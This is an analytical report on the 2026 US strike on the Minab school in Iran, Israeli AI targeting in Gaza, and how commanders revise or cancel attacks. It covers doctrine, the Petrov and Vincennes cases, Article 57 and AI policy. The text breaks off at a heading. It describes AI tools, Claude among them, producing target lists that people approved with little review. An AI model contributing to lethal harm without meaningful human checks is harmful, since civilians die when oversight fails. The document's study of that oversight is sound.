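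Anyone who looked at a recent picture had reason to doubt the old label. *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) includes an image from 1 December 2025, three months before the strike, that shows people standing in front of a walled-off, freshly painted school. Reuters also found the school in Iranian business listings.

At least one American analyst had noticed that the site had changed and recorded this in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times investigation. The tool had no link to the official target database, and the note never reached commanders.

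Other people reviewed the site several times in later years and left the entry as it was. Kaine (2026), a Democratic senator, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that the school "continued to be revalidated" as a legitimate target. The value of repeated review depends on whether each reviewer brings new evidence. If each of four reviewers independently had an even chance of spotting the change, all four would miss it only about 6 percent of the time. If all four relied on the same record and the same picture, the chance that they would all miss it could stay close to 50 percent, even with four approvals on the entry.

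The imagery behind the strike was reportedly seven years old, which would date it to about 2019, after the fence had gone up. Reviewers may therefore have had a picture that already showed the separation and still seen a naval base, because the site was recorded as one. Manzey's students did something similar when they opened the nitrogen reading and remembered it as normal. Albergotti's sources call the changes subtle and say that a reviewer who did not compare old and new photographs side by side would have had little reason to doubt the label.

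Target vetting, in which intelligence staff check that the information behind a target is still accurate, could have caught the error, but it is optional under US doctrine. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone asked for formal vetting.

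Responsibility for verifying the data was also divided. When data from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) is old, officers are expected to update it with imagery from a second agency, and Central Command is supposed to check what both agencies send. The New York Times notes that many officers would have shared this responsibility. Each could reasonably have assumed that another had verified the data. Military planners made a similar assumption in 1999, when the CIA mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. They assumed that the CIA had verified the site, and the airstrike killed three people.

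### The warnings

The most serious allegation is that commanders knew the list was out of date. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the targets was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings' on School Massacre*). The targets went onto the strike list anyway. Two of the sources said commanders had ignored the warnings for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war (Cohen, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*).

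If this is accurate, Minab differs from most of the earlier cases because a correct warning reached people who had the authority and time to act on it. The Vincennes's captain received false reports from his own team, and the Gettysburg's watch did not know that its IFF was failing.

However, the warning was general. Commanders were reportedly told that the data was old, but not that one of the buildings was a school. An officer who sees the same caution on many targets learns little about which to doubt, and may come to treat it as a formality. The analyst's 2019 note would have been much harder to dismiss. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* adds that analysts could not update everything before the strikes began, which suggests that some were trying.

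Hegseth had recently cut the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams by 90 percent, according to Michigan Public (2026). These teams provide a further check by helping commanders confirm that targets are military and draw up lists of places not to strike, including schools. Because their job is to ask whether a building is a school, they are more likely to notice one than people whose job is to produce targets.

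### The strike and the count of the dead

A UN fact-finding mission on Iran, which the Human Rights Council set up in 2022, published its account in September 2026. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026), the mission found that a Tomahawk cruise missile struck the school between 10.30 and 11.30 am, during the school week, and that the building was "the intended point of impact". Two munitions hit the school a short time apart, and the second struck the upper floor, where children had moved after the first.

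Operators can redirect newer Tomahawks in flight, so the commitment point may have come after launch. A later commitment point would have helped only if someone had learned during the flight what the building was.

Published death tolls range from 156 to 182. The local prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child (Crust News, *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms*, 2026). Independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children (Shalev, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*, 2026). In March, Iranian officials reported at least 175 deaths. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died, 182 in total. The two lowest figures are probably the most reliable, because they come from separate counts that nearly agree and the prosecutor's count lists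 the dead by category.

### What officials have confirmed

American officials have said little about the cause under their own names. On 19 May, Admiral Cooper acknowledged that the Pentagon's inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. President Trump at first blamed Iran. In June he said that "nobody did that on purpose", and in July that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces was "possible". He also doubted that any report could be conclusive.

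Nearly everything else comes from anonymous sources, but some claims are better supported than others. Several news organisations have separately confirmed the basic finding that the target data was out of date. The Washington Post (2026), for example, heard it from a US official and from a person familiar with the targeting. The 2019 note comes from a single newspaper's investigation. The claim about expediency comes from two people who spoke to one network and who may be judging their superiors' motives unfairly.

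According to the UN mission, the US acted on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and failed to verify it properly (The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*). The American leaks do not mention this intelligence. The mission's account and the story of a forgotten entry on an old list could both be true, though they seem to conflict. A new report about a person might have moved an old target up the list and made the whole file seem current, even though it added nothing about the building.

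The UN fact-finding mission concluded that the US had been reckless, not just negligent, because it was aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. The State Department did not consider the report credible. In *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, Rona (2026) thinks the mission could have made a more convincing case. The finding that the US was aware of the risk would be much stronger if the Pentagon's own records confirmed that warnings were bypassed.

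Those records remain secret. An officer from outside Central Command submitted the investigation's findings in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November. The Pentagon had not released it by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

The delay affects revision as well as accountability. After a strike, analysts normally assess the damage in three stages, and the third draws on all available intelligence to establish what happened. Cohen reports that nobody had ordered this third stage for Minab by early July. A US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. But according to Cohen's sources, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what investigators had learned while other commanders were still launching strikes on Iran.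 Those commanders may have been using target list entries with the same fault.

The staff who might have pressed for a fuller review had a recent reason to be cautious. A year earlier, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that US strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The assessment angered the White House, and the DIA's director later lost his job.

Trump's first public explanation of the strike is a small example of the same difficulty. The CIA initially told him that the missile did not look like a Tomahawk because its fins seemed too low. Within 24 hours, the agency saw from videos shot at other angles that it was wrong. By the time Trump spoke to reporters, Lowell writes, he had settled on the view that Iran was responsible. The original judgement was still circulating at the top after the analysts had revised it, and it is not clear when anyone told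 Trump about the correction.

### Old data or new speed

Many accounts hold that AI had little to do with Minab. Officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they attributed to ordinary human failings. Planners made a very similar mistake about a target in Belgrade 27 years earlier without any AI, which supports this view. The chronology also supports it, because people classified the building, failed to connect two databases and approved the entry again, all before the war.

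Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because software can compare thousands of satellite images for changes and a simple internet search would have turned up the school. This is plausible, but only if someone sets the software to check for such errors. Software that only ranks the entries in a database will rank a wrong one along with the others. Albergotti himself says that human reviewers would ask for a computer comparison after they noticed an anomaly, and at Minab they apparently noticed none.

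On the other reading, AI mattered because it made such a fast campaign possible. Klare cites analysts who argue that errors become more likely as people have less time to review what the software proposes. He also writes that, in Central Command's preliminary assessment, the school ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. The unpublished Pentagon report apparently supports part of this reading. According to Bloomberg, it blames flawed intelligence, old imagery and, in Crust News's words, "an overreliance on AI". If that is right, the officials who ruled out new technology as a cause in March did so too early.

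The role of Anthropic's Claude, which Maven still used at the time, is also in dispute. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that it did not create targets directly but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers. According to Lowell's source, planners could also use Claude to generate lists from the database. That last use seems the most relevant to a building that had been in the database for a decade, because the software would have selected an existing human judgement and passed it on.

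Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026).

Palantir's statement fits either reading. Software that accurately displays an outdated record is working as designed, so the absence of a fault is little evidence of whether the system made the record easier to act on than to question. Outsiders cannot test the statement while the investigation is secret. Amodei's answer is candid, but it shows a gap in learning from errors, because a developer that cannot find out how the military used its model in a strike that killed 120 children cannot correct whatever the model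 may have contributed.

Old data and human neglect explain why the entry was wrong. Speed may explain why nobody corrected it during the final weeks, when commanders wanted more targets than their analysts could check. Maven made it practical to plan 1,000 strikes for one day, but people chose that number, and they could have chosen 600 checked targets instead. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. The software also arrived when few people were left who knew how to question a target file. Shanahan said targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism, and that in 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts.

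The published evidence does not show how much the tempo mattered. The most useful fact would be how long the last reviewer spent on the Minab entry. A two-minute review would support the second reading, while an unhurried hour with the same old picture would support the first and suggest that the school might have been hit in a slower war too.

### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 raised a similar question about newly generated targets. Two systems became well known. The Gospel recommends buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender identifies people as suspected militants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army had once produced about 50 targets a year in Gaza and could produce 100 in a day with the new technology.

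Yuval Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers for *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972. They described a system that rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be a militant. It marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. A manual check of several hundred names found the system right about 90 percent of the time. After that check, about two weeks into the war, the army let officers adopt the system's lists without examining the underlying data. One officer reported spending around 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man.

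At 20 seconds each, one person could check all 37,000 names in about 26 working days. With an error rate of 10 percent, about 3,700 people would be wrongly marked. Reviewers who checked for a male voice or name, on the assumption that Hamas's fighters are men, would catch only the women among them. They would miss a man who had the same nickname as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. The reviewers had the authority to reject a name, but they would seldom find a reason to do so from this check.

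The Israeli army denied this account. It said that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently. The disagreement is partly about what to call the software, but the important question for revision is whether the independent examinations took place. On this, the officers' testimony and the official position directly conflict. A rule could require independent examinations even if officers under pressure spent only 20 seconds on a target.

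The Minab entry was wrong about a building's use, which had changed over years. In Gaza, officers often wanted to strike a person at home, and a person's location could change within hours. Abraham's sources described bombing houses after the intended target had left, because nobody checked again before the strike, so an attack could be wrong even if the identification had been correct earlier that day.

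Later reporting puts more weight on the rules that commanders set. *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* (Kingsley et al., The New York Times, 2024) describes an order issued on 7 October that let officers endanger up to 20 civilians in a single strike. In earlier conflicts, officers had often required that no civilians be hurt and had rarely accepted a risk to ten or more. The army used up much of its target database within days, then turned to software to find more targets. It acknowledged that its rules had changed but maintained that they were lawful.

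Commanders could also make Lavender mark more people by lowering the score at which someone counted as a target or widening the definition of a militant. One of Abraham's sources recalled that a broader definition had brought in police officers and civil defence workers. Someone reviewing a single name could not change either choice. Even with half an hour instead of 20 seconds, a reviewer who confirmed that a man was a junior Hamas member would have passed the strike on, and the limit of 20 civilians would still have applied.

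The commanders' thresholds therefore explain much of the civilian toll better than the software does, although the two worked together, because more people die under a permissive rule when there are more targets to apply it to. It also means that the most effective revisions were made at the top. Kingsley and colleagues report that from November 2023 the army halved the number of civilians whom officers could endanger in strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. The new limit was still well above the pre-war norm, but it applied to every later strike of that kind, however little time the reviewer had.

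## How commanders change decisions already made: doctrine, practice and law

The Israeli army revised a decision at the top when it halved its limit on civilian casualties. Most revisions in war are smaller, as when a staff moves a battalion, drops a target or tells a crew to wait. Under US Army doctrine, planners try to prepare for such changes by writing down when the commander will have to choose and what information the choice depends on.

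### Decision points

*The Operations Process* (ADP 5-0, 2019), an Army manual, defines a decision point as a point in space and time at which the commander or staff expects to make a key decision about a course of action. Planners tie decision points to the commander's critical information requirements, the few facts a timely decision depends on. These can concern the enemy, such as which road a column is taking, or friendly forces, such as whether a unit has enough fuel.

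The plan also contains alternatives. A branch is an option for changing the current operation if a foreseen event occurs. A sequel is a follow-on operation that depends on how the current one ends.

Suppose an enemy tank column could cross a river by a northern or a southern bridge. A brigade's reserve battalion waits midway between them. The base plan sends it north, and a branch sends it south. The trigger for the branch is a sighting of ten or more tanks passing a junction on the southern road, which a drone is watching. The enemy can reach either bridge by 06:00 at the earliest, so the staff works backwards from that time:

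| Time | Event | Time needed before the next event |
|---|---|---|
| 03:40 | Last useful report from the drone | 10 minutes to check it |
| 03:50 | Latest time for the decision | 20 minutes to issue orders |
| 04:10 | Battalion starts moving | 70 minutes on the road |
| 05:20 | Battalion reaches the bridge | 40 minutes to take up positions |
| 06:00 | Battalion is ready; enemy may arrive | |

If the commander sends the battalion north at 03:50 and learns at 04:30 that the tanks are on the southern road, the battalion has already driven north for 20 minutes. It halts for new orders, drives back, continues to the southern bridge and takes up positions there by 07:00, an hour late. The commander can still physically change the decision at 04:30, but nobody will defend the bridge during that hour.

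Faster staff work lets a commander decide later. If software cut the time needed for orders from 20 minutes to five, the commander could wait until 04:05. *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) reports on a tool that could save this kind of time. A commander can use the time saved to wait for better information or to act sooner, but only waiting makes a wrong decision less likely.

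The plan also has to cover missing reports. If the drone crashes at 03:00, the staff will receive no report of tanks, just as if the enemy had taken the northern road. A careful staff therefore decides beforehand what to do if no answer comes, and makes sure that someone reports the loss of the drone.

Fixing a trigger in advance may also protect against the confirmation bias that Tolcott and colleagues found in Army intelligence analysts. A commander who agreed at midnight that ten tanks would be the trigger will find it harder to dismiss them as a deception at 03:30. But an enemy who guesses a rigid trigger can set it off by sending ten tanks down a road as a feint.

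### Carrying out the plan and adjusting it

Army doctrine separates execution decisions from adjustment decisions. In an execution decision, the commander chooses an option already in the order, such as the branch to the southern bridge. In an adjustment decision, the commander modifies the order to respond to a threat or opportunity that planners did not anticipate. If the tanks began crossing the river at an unmarked ford, the brigade would have to adjust its order.

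Adjustment is harder because no one has prepared the orders or assigned a sensor to watch for the event. Someone must first notice that the situation differs from the plan, and then judge whether the difference matters. The Army uses the rapid decision-making and synchronization process for this. Leaders compare the situation with the order, determine what kind of decision is needed, develop a response, check that it will work and carry it out. They look for a timely answer that fits the commander's intent rather than the best possible one, much as Klein's experts take the first workable option.

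Staffs usually make either kind of change with a fragmentary order, which amends a standing operation order. According to an older Army manual, *FM 3-7*, a fragmentary order normally follows the format of the full order but includes only the items that change. A change such as "Reserve moves to southern bridge" takes seconds to read, whereas a complete new order might take an hour to write and absorb.

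Any part of the earlier order that the short order doesn't mention remains in force, including any assumption that was wrong from the start. After five amendments, a unit that missed the third may also be working from a different plan from its neighbours. Software could help by showing every unit the full current order with the changes marked.

Decision points work only for judgements that planners recognise as uncertain. In the example, planners know that the enemy's route is uncertain and have assigned a drone to it. They normally receive a building's entry in a target database as fact, so they have no reason to attach a trigger or a latest time to it.

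### An abort rule that worked, and what it cost

The American attempt to rescue hostages from Tehran in April 1980 shows how a rule set in advance can make a painful reversal possible. Planners had set a minimum of six working helicopters at a desert landing site inside Iran. Eight took off and six arrived, but one of those had a failed hydraulic system. The ground commander, Colonel Charles Beckwith, recommended abandoning the mission, and President Carter approved.

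By then, the men in the desert were under pressure to go on after years of national frustration and months of preparation. But the rule set an agreed minimum, so they only had to count the helicopters rather than argue about whether five might be enough.

One of the two missing helicopters had turned back in a dust storm. A review led by Admiral James Holloway found that its pilot would probably have continued if he had known the weather at the landing site was clear. The force was keeping radio silence, so the information never reached him. Carter's decision was sound on the facts he had, but better communication during the flight might have given the force a sixth helicopter and made the decision unnecessary.

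Turning back was dangerous too. As the force prepared to leave, a helicopter struck a transport aircraft full of fuel, and eight servicemen died. Planners often work out how to carry out an attack in far more detail than how to get the units home if it is cancelled.

### Headquarters that target with data

The sociologist Anthony King argues in *Digital Targeting* (2024) that armed forces have mainly used AI to process data, which has improved their intelligence and especially their targeting. He bases this on two cases, Covid testing in Liverpool in 2020 and the American headquarters that supported Ukraine in 2022. Most public debate about military AI instead concerns weapons that fire by themselves.

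The two cases are useful to compare because the consequences of a mistake differ so much between them. In Liverpool, soldiers helped to run mass testing. If a test centre was in the wrong neighbourhood, low attendance would show this within days and the organisers could move it. They could therefore act on imperfect data and correct mistakes as they went.

A headquarters choosing artillery targets gets worse feedback, and it cannot undo a hit. The New York Times reported in 2025 that American staff in Germany gave Ukrainian forces Russian locations, which they called "points of interest" to avoid calling them targets. Ukrainian forces decided whether to strike, so an American analyst who came to doubt a location had to alert a Ukrainian commander before the guns fired.

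King's argument also implies that the most important revisions in such a headquarters are those made to data. If a commander changes a strike order without correcting the record behind it, the same location may reappear on the next day's list.

### Petrov's false alarm

The best-known case of someone overruling a machine in a command post took place near Moscow on the night of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the centre that received data from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more, and rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm.

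Petrov explained his reasons in later interviews. He expected a real first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, since launching only five would leave the United States open to retaliation. He knew that the satellite system was new and didn't fully trust it. Operators looking for the missiles by other means told him they saw nothing, though by his account the protocol gave priority to the computer. He was also an engineer who knew the system from the inside, and said that his colleagues, as career soldiers, had learned to obey orders.

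He was not certain. Thirty years later, he told the BBC he thought the odds had been about even. Sunlight reflecting off high clouds probably caused the alarm.

Petrov and the Vincennes crew both set aside what their instruments showed because of what they expected, although people often tell Petrov's story as a triumph of human instinct over machinery. The Vincennes crew expected an attack, while Petrov expected that any attack would be large and so disbelieved a warning of a small one. His expectation was better founded, but it was open to question because Soviet planners took seriously the danger of a few missiles aimed at the Soviet leadership.

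His judgement stands out most clearly because he could soon find out whether it was wrong. Real missiles would have come within range of ground radars some minutes later. His report that the alarm was false could then have been corrected, with the loss of those minutes, whereas nobody could have recalled a retaliatory launch. When one error is so much easier to undo than the other, a person who thinks both equally likely has good reason to risk that one. The same reasoning doesn't help much when a ship's captain must decide whether to fire on a possible attacker, because neither a missile hit on the ship nor the destruction of an airliner can be undone.

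Petrov's part in preventing a war is easy to overstate. He could not launch anything, and Russia's mission to the UN argued in 2006 that a retaliatory decision would have required confirmation from several systems. But if he had reported an attack instead of a malfunction, the later checks would have started from that report, at a time of severe tension between the Soviet Union and the United States.

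### When every source agrees

Unlike Petrov, Ray Ramos had no conflicting evidence when he led a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009. *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026) recounts that radio intercepts showed the enemy tracking his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it. "Every input I had pointed in the same direction," he writes. He authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

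Agreement among three sources is weaker evidence than it seems if all three would have reported the same thing whether or not the conclusion drawn from them was true. Snipers who see figures moving on a ridge, but can't tell whether they are enemy fighters or friendly soldiers, will report movement either way. Ramos needed to know where every friendly soldier was at that moment, and none of his three sources gave him that information.

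Ramos thinks that AI might have changed the outcome by combining sensor feeds and pointing out contradictions. He opposes letting it make the decision, because ground combat is too chaotic for software to judge. He accepts that autonomous weapons may work in the air, where he thinks objects are easy to tell apart. The Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns make that exception hard to accept.

Staffs that use current AI tools have given less first-hand detail about changing a decision. The battle managers who spoke about the Air Force's trials in 2025 and 2026 did not describe cancelling an action that the software had supported. An account as frank as Ramos's, from an officer who approved a wrong recommendation, would be much more useful than more figures on speed.

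### What discourages reversal

Changing an order disrupts the work of people who had no part in the original mistake. If planners drop one target from a raid, they may have to reroute escorts, tankers and other strike aircraft. The commander sees this disruption at once, while the benefit of avoiding a wrong strike is only probable. Disruption is sometimes a good reason to leave an order alone, since a battalion sent back and forth between two bridges may defend neither.

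Rank discourages people from objecting. The best figures on this come from civil aviation. In 1994 the US National Transportation Safety Board reviewed 37 major airline accidents and found that in 31 of them a crew member had failed to monitor or challenge another's error. The captain was flying in about four-fifths of the accidents, although captains and first officers normally share the flying. This imbalance is consistent with juniors hesitating to correct their superiors, though captains may also take the more difficult flights, which would explain some of it. On the night the Gettysburg fired on two friendly jets, a watch officer on the group's staff gave no order to stop for nearly five minutes, but the published accounts do not establish that deference was the reason.

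Commanders can be blamed as severely for failing to act as for acting wrongly. In May 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles, killing 37 sailors. The ship had not fired back, and the Navy relieved and reprimanded its captain. Just over a year later, the captain of the Vincennes fired on an airliner in the same waters and kept his command. Officers could easily have concluded that hesitating was riskier for their careers than firing. More recent cases are less one-sided. Investigators blamed the Gettysburg's captain for firing, and an Army board wanted to reprimand the Patriot officer who failed to abort.

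Overruling software may increase the blame a person receives if they turn out to be wrong. Bernstein and colleagues (2025) tested this with mock jurors who read about a radiologist accused of missing a brain bleed. About 56 percent sided with the patient when no AI was involved, and about 73 percent did so when an AI had detected the bleed and the radiologist had not. A military board may judge differently from jurors in a medical case, but an officer who rejects a correct warning faces a similar problem. The software's advice is on record, and the officer's reason for rejecting it may be only an unease that is hard to explain.

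An officer who correctly rejects a system's warning can still be disciplined. Petrov's superiors reprimanded him for failing to complete the duty log during the alarm. He believed that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system.

### The duty to cancel an attack

International law makes some reversals compulsory. Under Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that its target is military. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

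The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol. But the International Committee of the Red Cross regards both duties as customary law, which binds all states. The Pentagon's law of war manual also lists cancelling or suspending an attack in light of new information among the precautions that forces may need to take.

The duty to verify applies before anyone suspects a mistake, while the duty to cancel begins only when a mistake becomes apparent and continues until the attack can no longer be stopped. When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that the duty to cancel extends only to people who have the authority and practical possibility to cancel the attack.

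Britain's reading is sensible, as the law can hardly require people to stop a missile they have no power to stop. But an analyst may know that a building is a school and have no authority over the strike, while the operator who could divert the missile sees only coordinates. Under this reading, neither has violated the duty to cancel, even though together they had the knowledge and control needed to cancel the strike.

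A NATO attack on a railway bridge at Grdelica in Serbia in April 1999 tested this duty when the crew had only seconds to act. A passenger train came onto the bridge just before the first missile arrived, and the missile hit it. The crew now had new information and a second missile still to fire. They fired it at the other end of the bridge, and it also hit the train. A committee advising the prosecutor of the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia agreed that the first strike did not call for an investigation. Its members disagreed about whether the second was reckless, but recommended no investigation of that either.

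### What counts as apparent

Article 57 does not specify to whom a mistake must be apparent. This mattered less when the only information about a target was in a folder the commander could read. A targeting platform may hold thousands of records that contradict its recommendation and that no one has opened.

On a narrow reading, a mistake is apparent only when a person who can stop the attack actually recognises it. This keeps the duty clear and avoids judging officers with hindsight, but it means that software that hides contrary data from its users reduces their legal duty to cancel. On a broader reading, a mistake is apparent if a reasonable commander would have recognised it by making reasonable use of the information available. The Yugoslavia tribunal used a similar test in 2003 to judge whether an attacker should have expected excessive civilian casualties.

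The readings diverge most when the information is nearby but out of sight:

| Where the contrary information is | Narrow reading | Broader reading |
|---|---|---|
| In a warning that the operator has read and understood | Apparent | Apparent |
| In the same platform, one search away | Not apparent | Probably apparent, if there was time to search |
| In an unconnected database elsewhere in the force | Not apparent | Doubtful during the attack, more arguable over weeks of planning |
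| Nowhere, because nobody collected it | Not apparent | Not apparent |

Treating everything in an armed force's computers as apparent to the force would be unworkable. In a collection as large as Maven's, some record will contradict the identification of almost any target. A duty to cancel whenever such a record exists would stop nearly every attack, including those where the contradicting record is wrong.

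The broader reading seems the most defensible because it fits the existing duty to do everything feasible to verify targets. It also means that the duty expands as technology improves. If software can compare old and new images of a building in seconds, a commander can no longer call that comparison impractical. An armed force that buys faster tools for finding targets may therefore take on a stronger obligation to use them to check targets. The opposing argument is that military need also helps determine what is feasible, and commanders hunting a mobile launcher may not have time to check.

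Dorsey and Bo argue in *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* that the legal risks of decision support are overlooked, and that regulators and armed forces should consider them, not only autonomous weapons. With two other researchers, they told the UN that decision-support software is now used in several phases of targeting, from developing and ranking targets to carrying out the mission (Dorsey, Bo and colleagues). Information that contradicts a targeting decision can therefore surface, or disappear, long after lawyers have reviewed the target.

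Critics warned at a hearing in Washington in September 2026 that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Human Rights Watch argues in *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) that a force that deliberately shortens the time for checking cannot then use lack of time as an excuse. This argument is persuasive for fixed targets but weaker when the enemy sets the pace, as with an incoming missile.

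Individuals may escape liability even when the institution had the right information. After the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, the same advisory committee concluded that neither the aircrew nor senior leaders should be held criminally responsible, because another agency had given them the wrong target. That is fair to each person, but it gives nobody in the chain a personal reason to ask where the coordinates came from. The United States did pay compensation to China and to the victims' families.

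### Policy on human judgement

The Department of Defense sets American policy on autonomous weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive requires these weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Operators must be able to understand the interface, see the system's status, and switch functions on and off. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, the directive dates from 2012 and had a major update in January 2023.

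US officials have defended the word "appropriate" as deliberately flexible, since a missile defence system and a drone strike require different degrees of control. But a commander who approves a target after ten seconds and one who spends an hour on it could both claim to have met the standard.

The directive concerns weapon systems, so a platform that recommends targets to a person can fall outside it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to strike as itself a weapon system, which would require a new definition. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and to review it every year after that. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline.

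Five days after the memorandum, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill with more specific rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The bill would require systems to let people intervene or terminate an action, give them enough monitoring data to know when to do so, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. The Pentagon would also have to keep a register of failures and near misses. The target-selection records could matter most for revision, because a reviewer could use them to trace a bad recommendation to its source and correct it there.

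The draft was a committee text, not law, and it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. It assigned realistic testing to an office that faced a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. In April, the Pentagon had approved a new version of its targeting doctrine that opened the way to more AI in designating targets, according to documents seen by Bloomberg and described in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

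The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it. The declaration calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and reduces the risk of automation bias. It also calls for states to keep the ability to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration is not binding, and it relies on training, which helped only a little in Skitka's experiment.

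UN talks on autonomous weapons, held by a group of government experts (the GGE on LAWS), have produced a text but no treaty. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), in its version of 18 December 2025, provisionally describes a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. Software like Maven, which recommends a strike for a person to order, appears to fall outside that description, even if the person spends very little time on the decision.

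According to WILPF, a women's peace organisation, the number of states supporting negotiations grew from over 40 to over 70 during one week of talks in March 2026. On 5 September, the Dutch foreign minister announced that 128 states had reached consensus on a text. The text was not yet public when The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared.

The states then had to decide in November whether to turn it into law. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) describes how Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", whose content and legal status remain open. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both American and Russian opposition. Because the talks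 work by consensus, either country can also block the outcome of the next round.

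## Measures that help people revise

The power to stop an attack helps little if decision-makers have no reason to doubt the target or learn of the mistake too late. Some measures bring them contrary information. Others make them more likely to take that information seriously, or give them more time and a better way to stop the attack. Most tests have examined whether people noticed more or reasoned better, and very few have examined whether they dropped a wrong decision.

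### Judging before seeing the advice

People who record their own judgement before seeing the software's advice can compare the two. Recording it gives them no new information, but it may help them give weight to what they already have. The airline pilots who sketched routes before seeing the computer's plan were less likely to accept a poor one. The West Point cadets also judged first, and followed wrong advice in about 8 percent of easy rounds. The figure was 65 percent for Skitka's students, who had the aid's instructions from the start. Much of that gap probably has other causes, since the students were doing several tasks at once and the cadets only one.

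In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested ways of presenting AI advice on 199 people. Some had to decide before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. Taken together, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than showing the advice with an explanation did. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most, so a military staff might well switch such a step off if it could.

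People who judge a case before seeing the AI's advice can also become less willing to change their answer. In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional finding first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. The extra step did not lengthen the task.

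If people become more resistant to all advice, the measure involves a trade-off. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts who see a recommendation first accept 95 percent of valid targets and 60 percent of invalid ones, while analysts who judge first accept 88 and 30 percent:

| Software recommends 100 targets | Invalid targets approved, advice first | Invalid targets approved, judging first | Extra valid targets rejected by judging first |
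|---|---|---|---|
| 90 valid, 10 invalid | 6 | 3 | about 6 |
| 70 valid, 30 invalid | 18 | 9 | about 5 |

Rejecting a valid target usually delays a planned strike on a building, so the exchange looks worthwhile even with accurate software. It looks much worse for a crew under missile attack. Patriot's software also classifies tracks as they appear, and a crew watching 50 tracks could hardly label each one before seeing the computer's answer.

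Analysts might cling less to their first answer if they initially wrote down only what they see, such as a fence between the building and the base, and left the verdict until after the advice. They could then check the advice against their observations without having already committed to an answer. Nobody appears to have tested this on targeting staff.

### Showing the evidence against a reading

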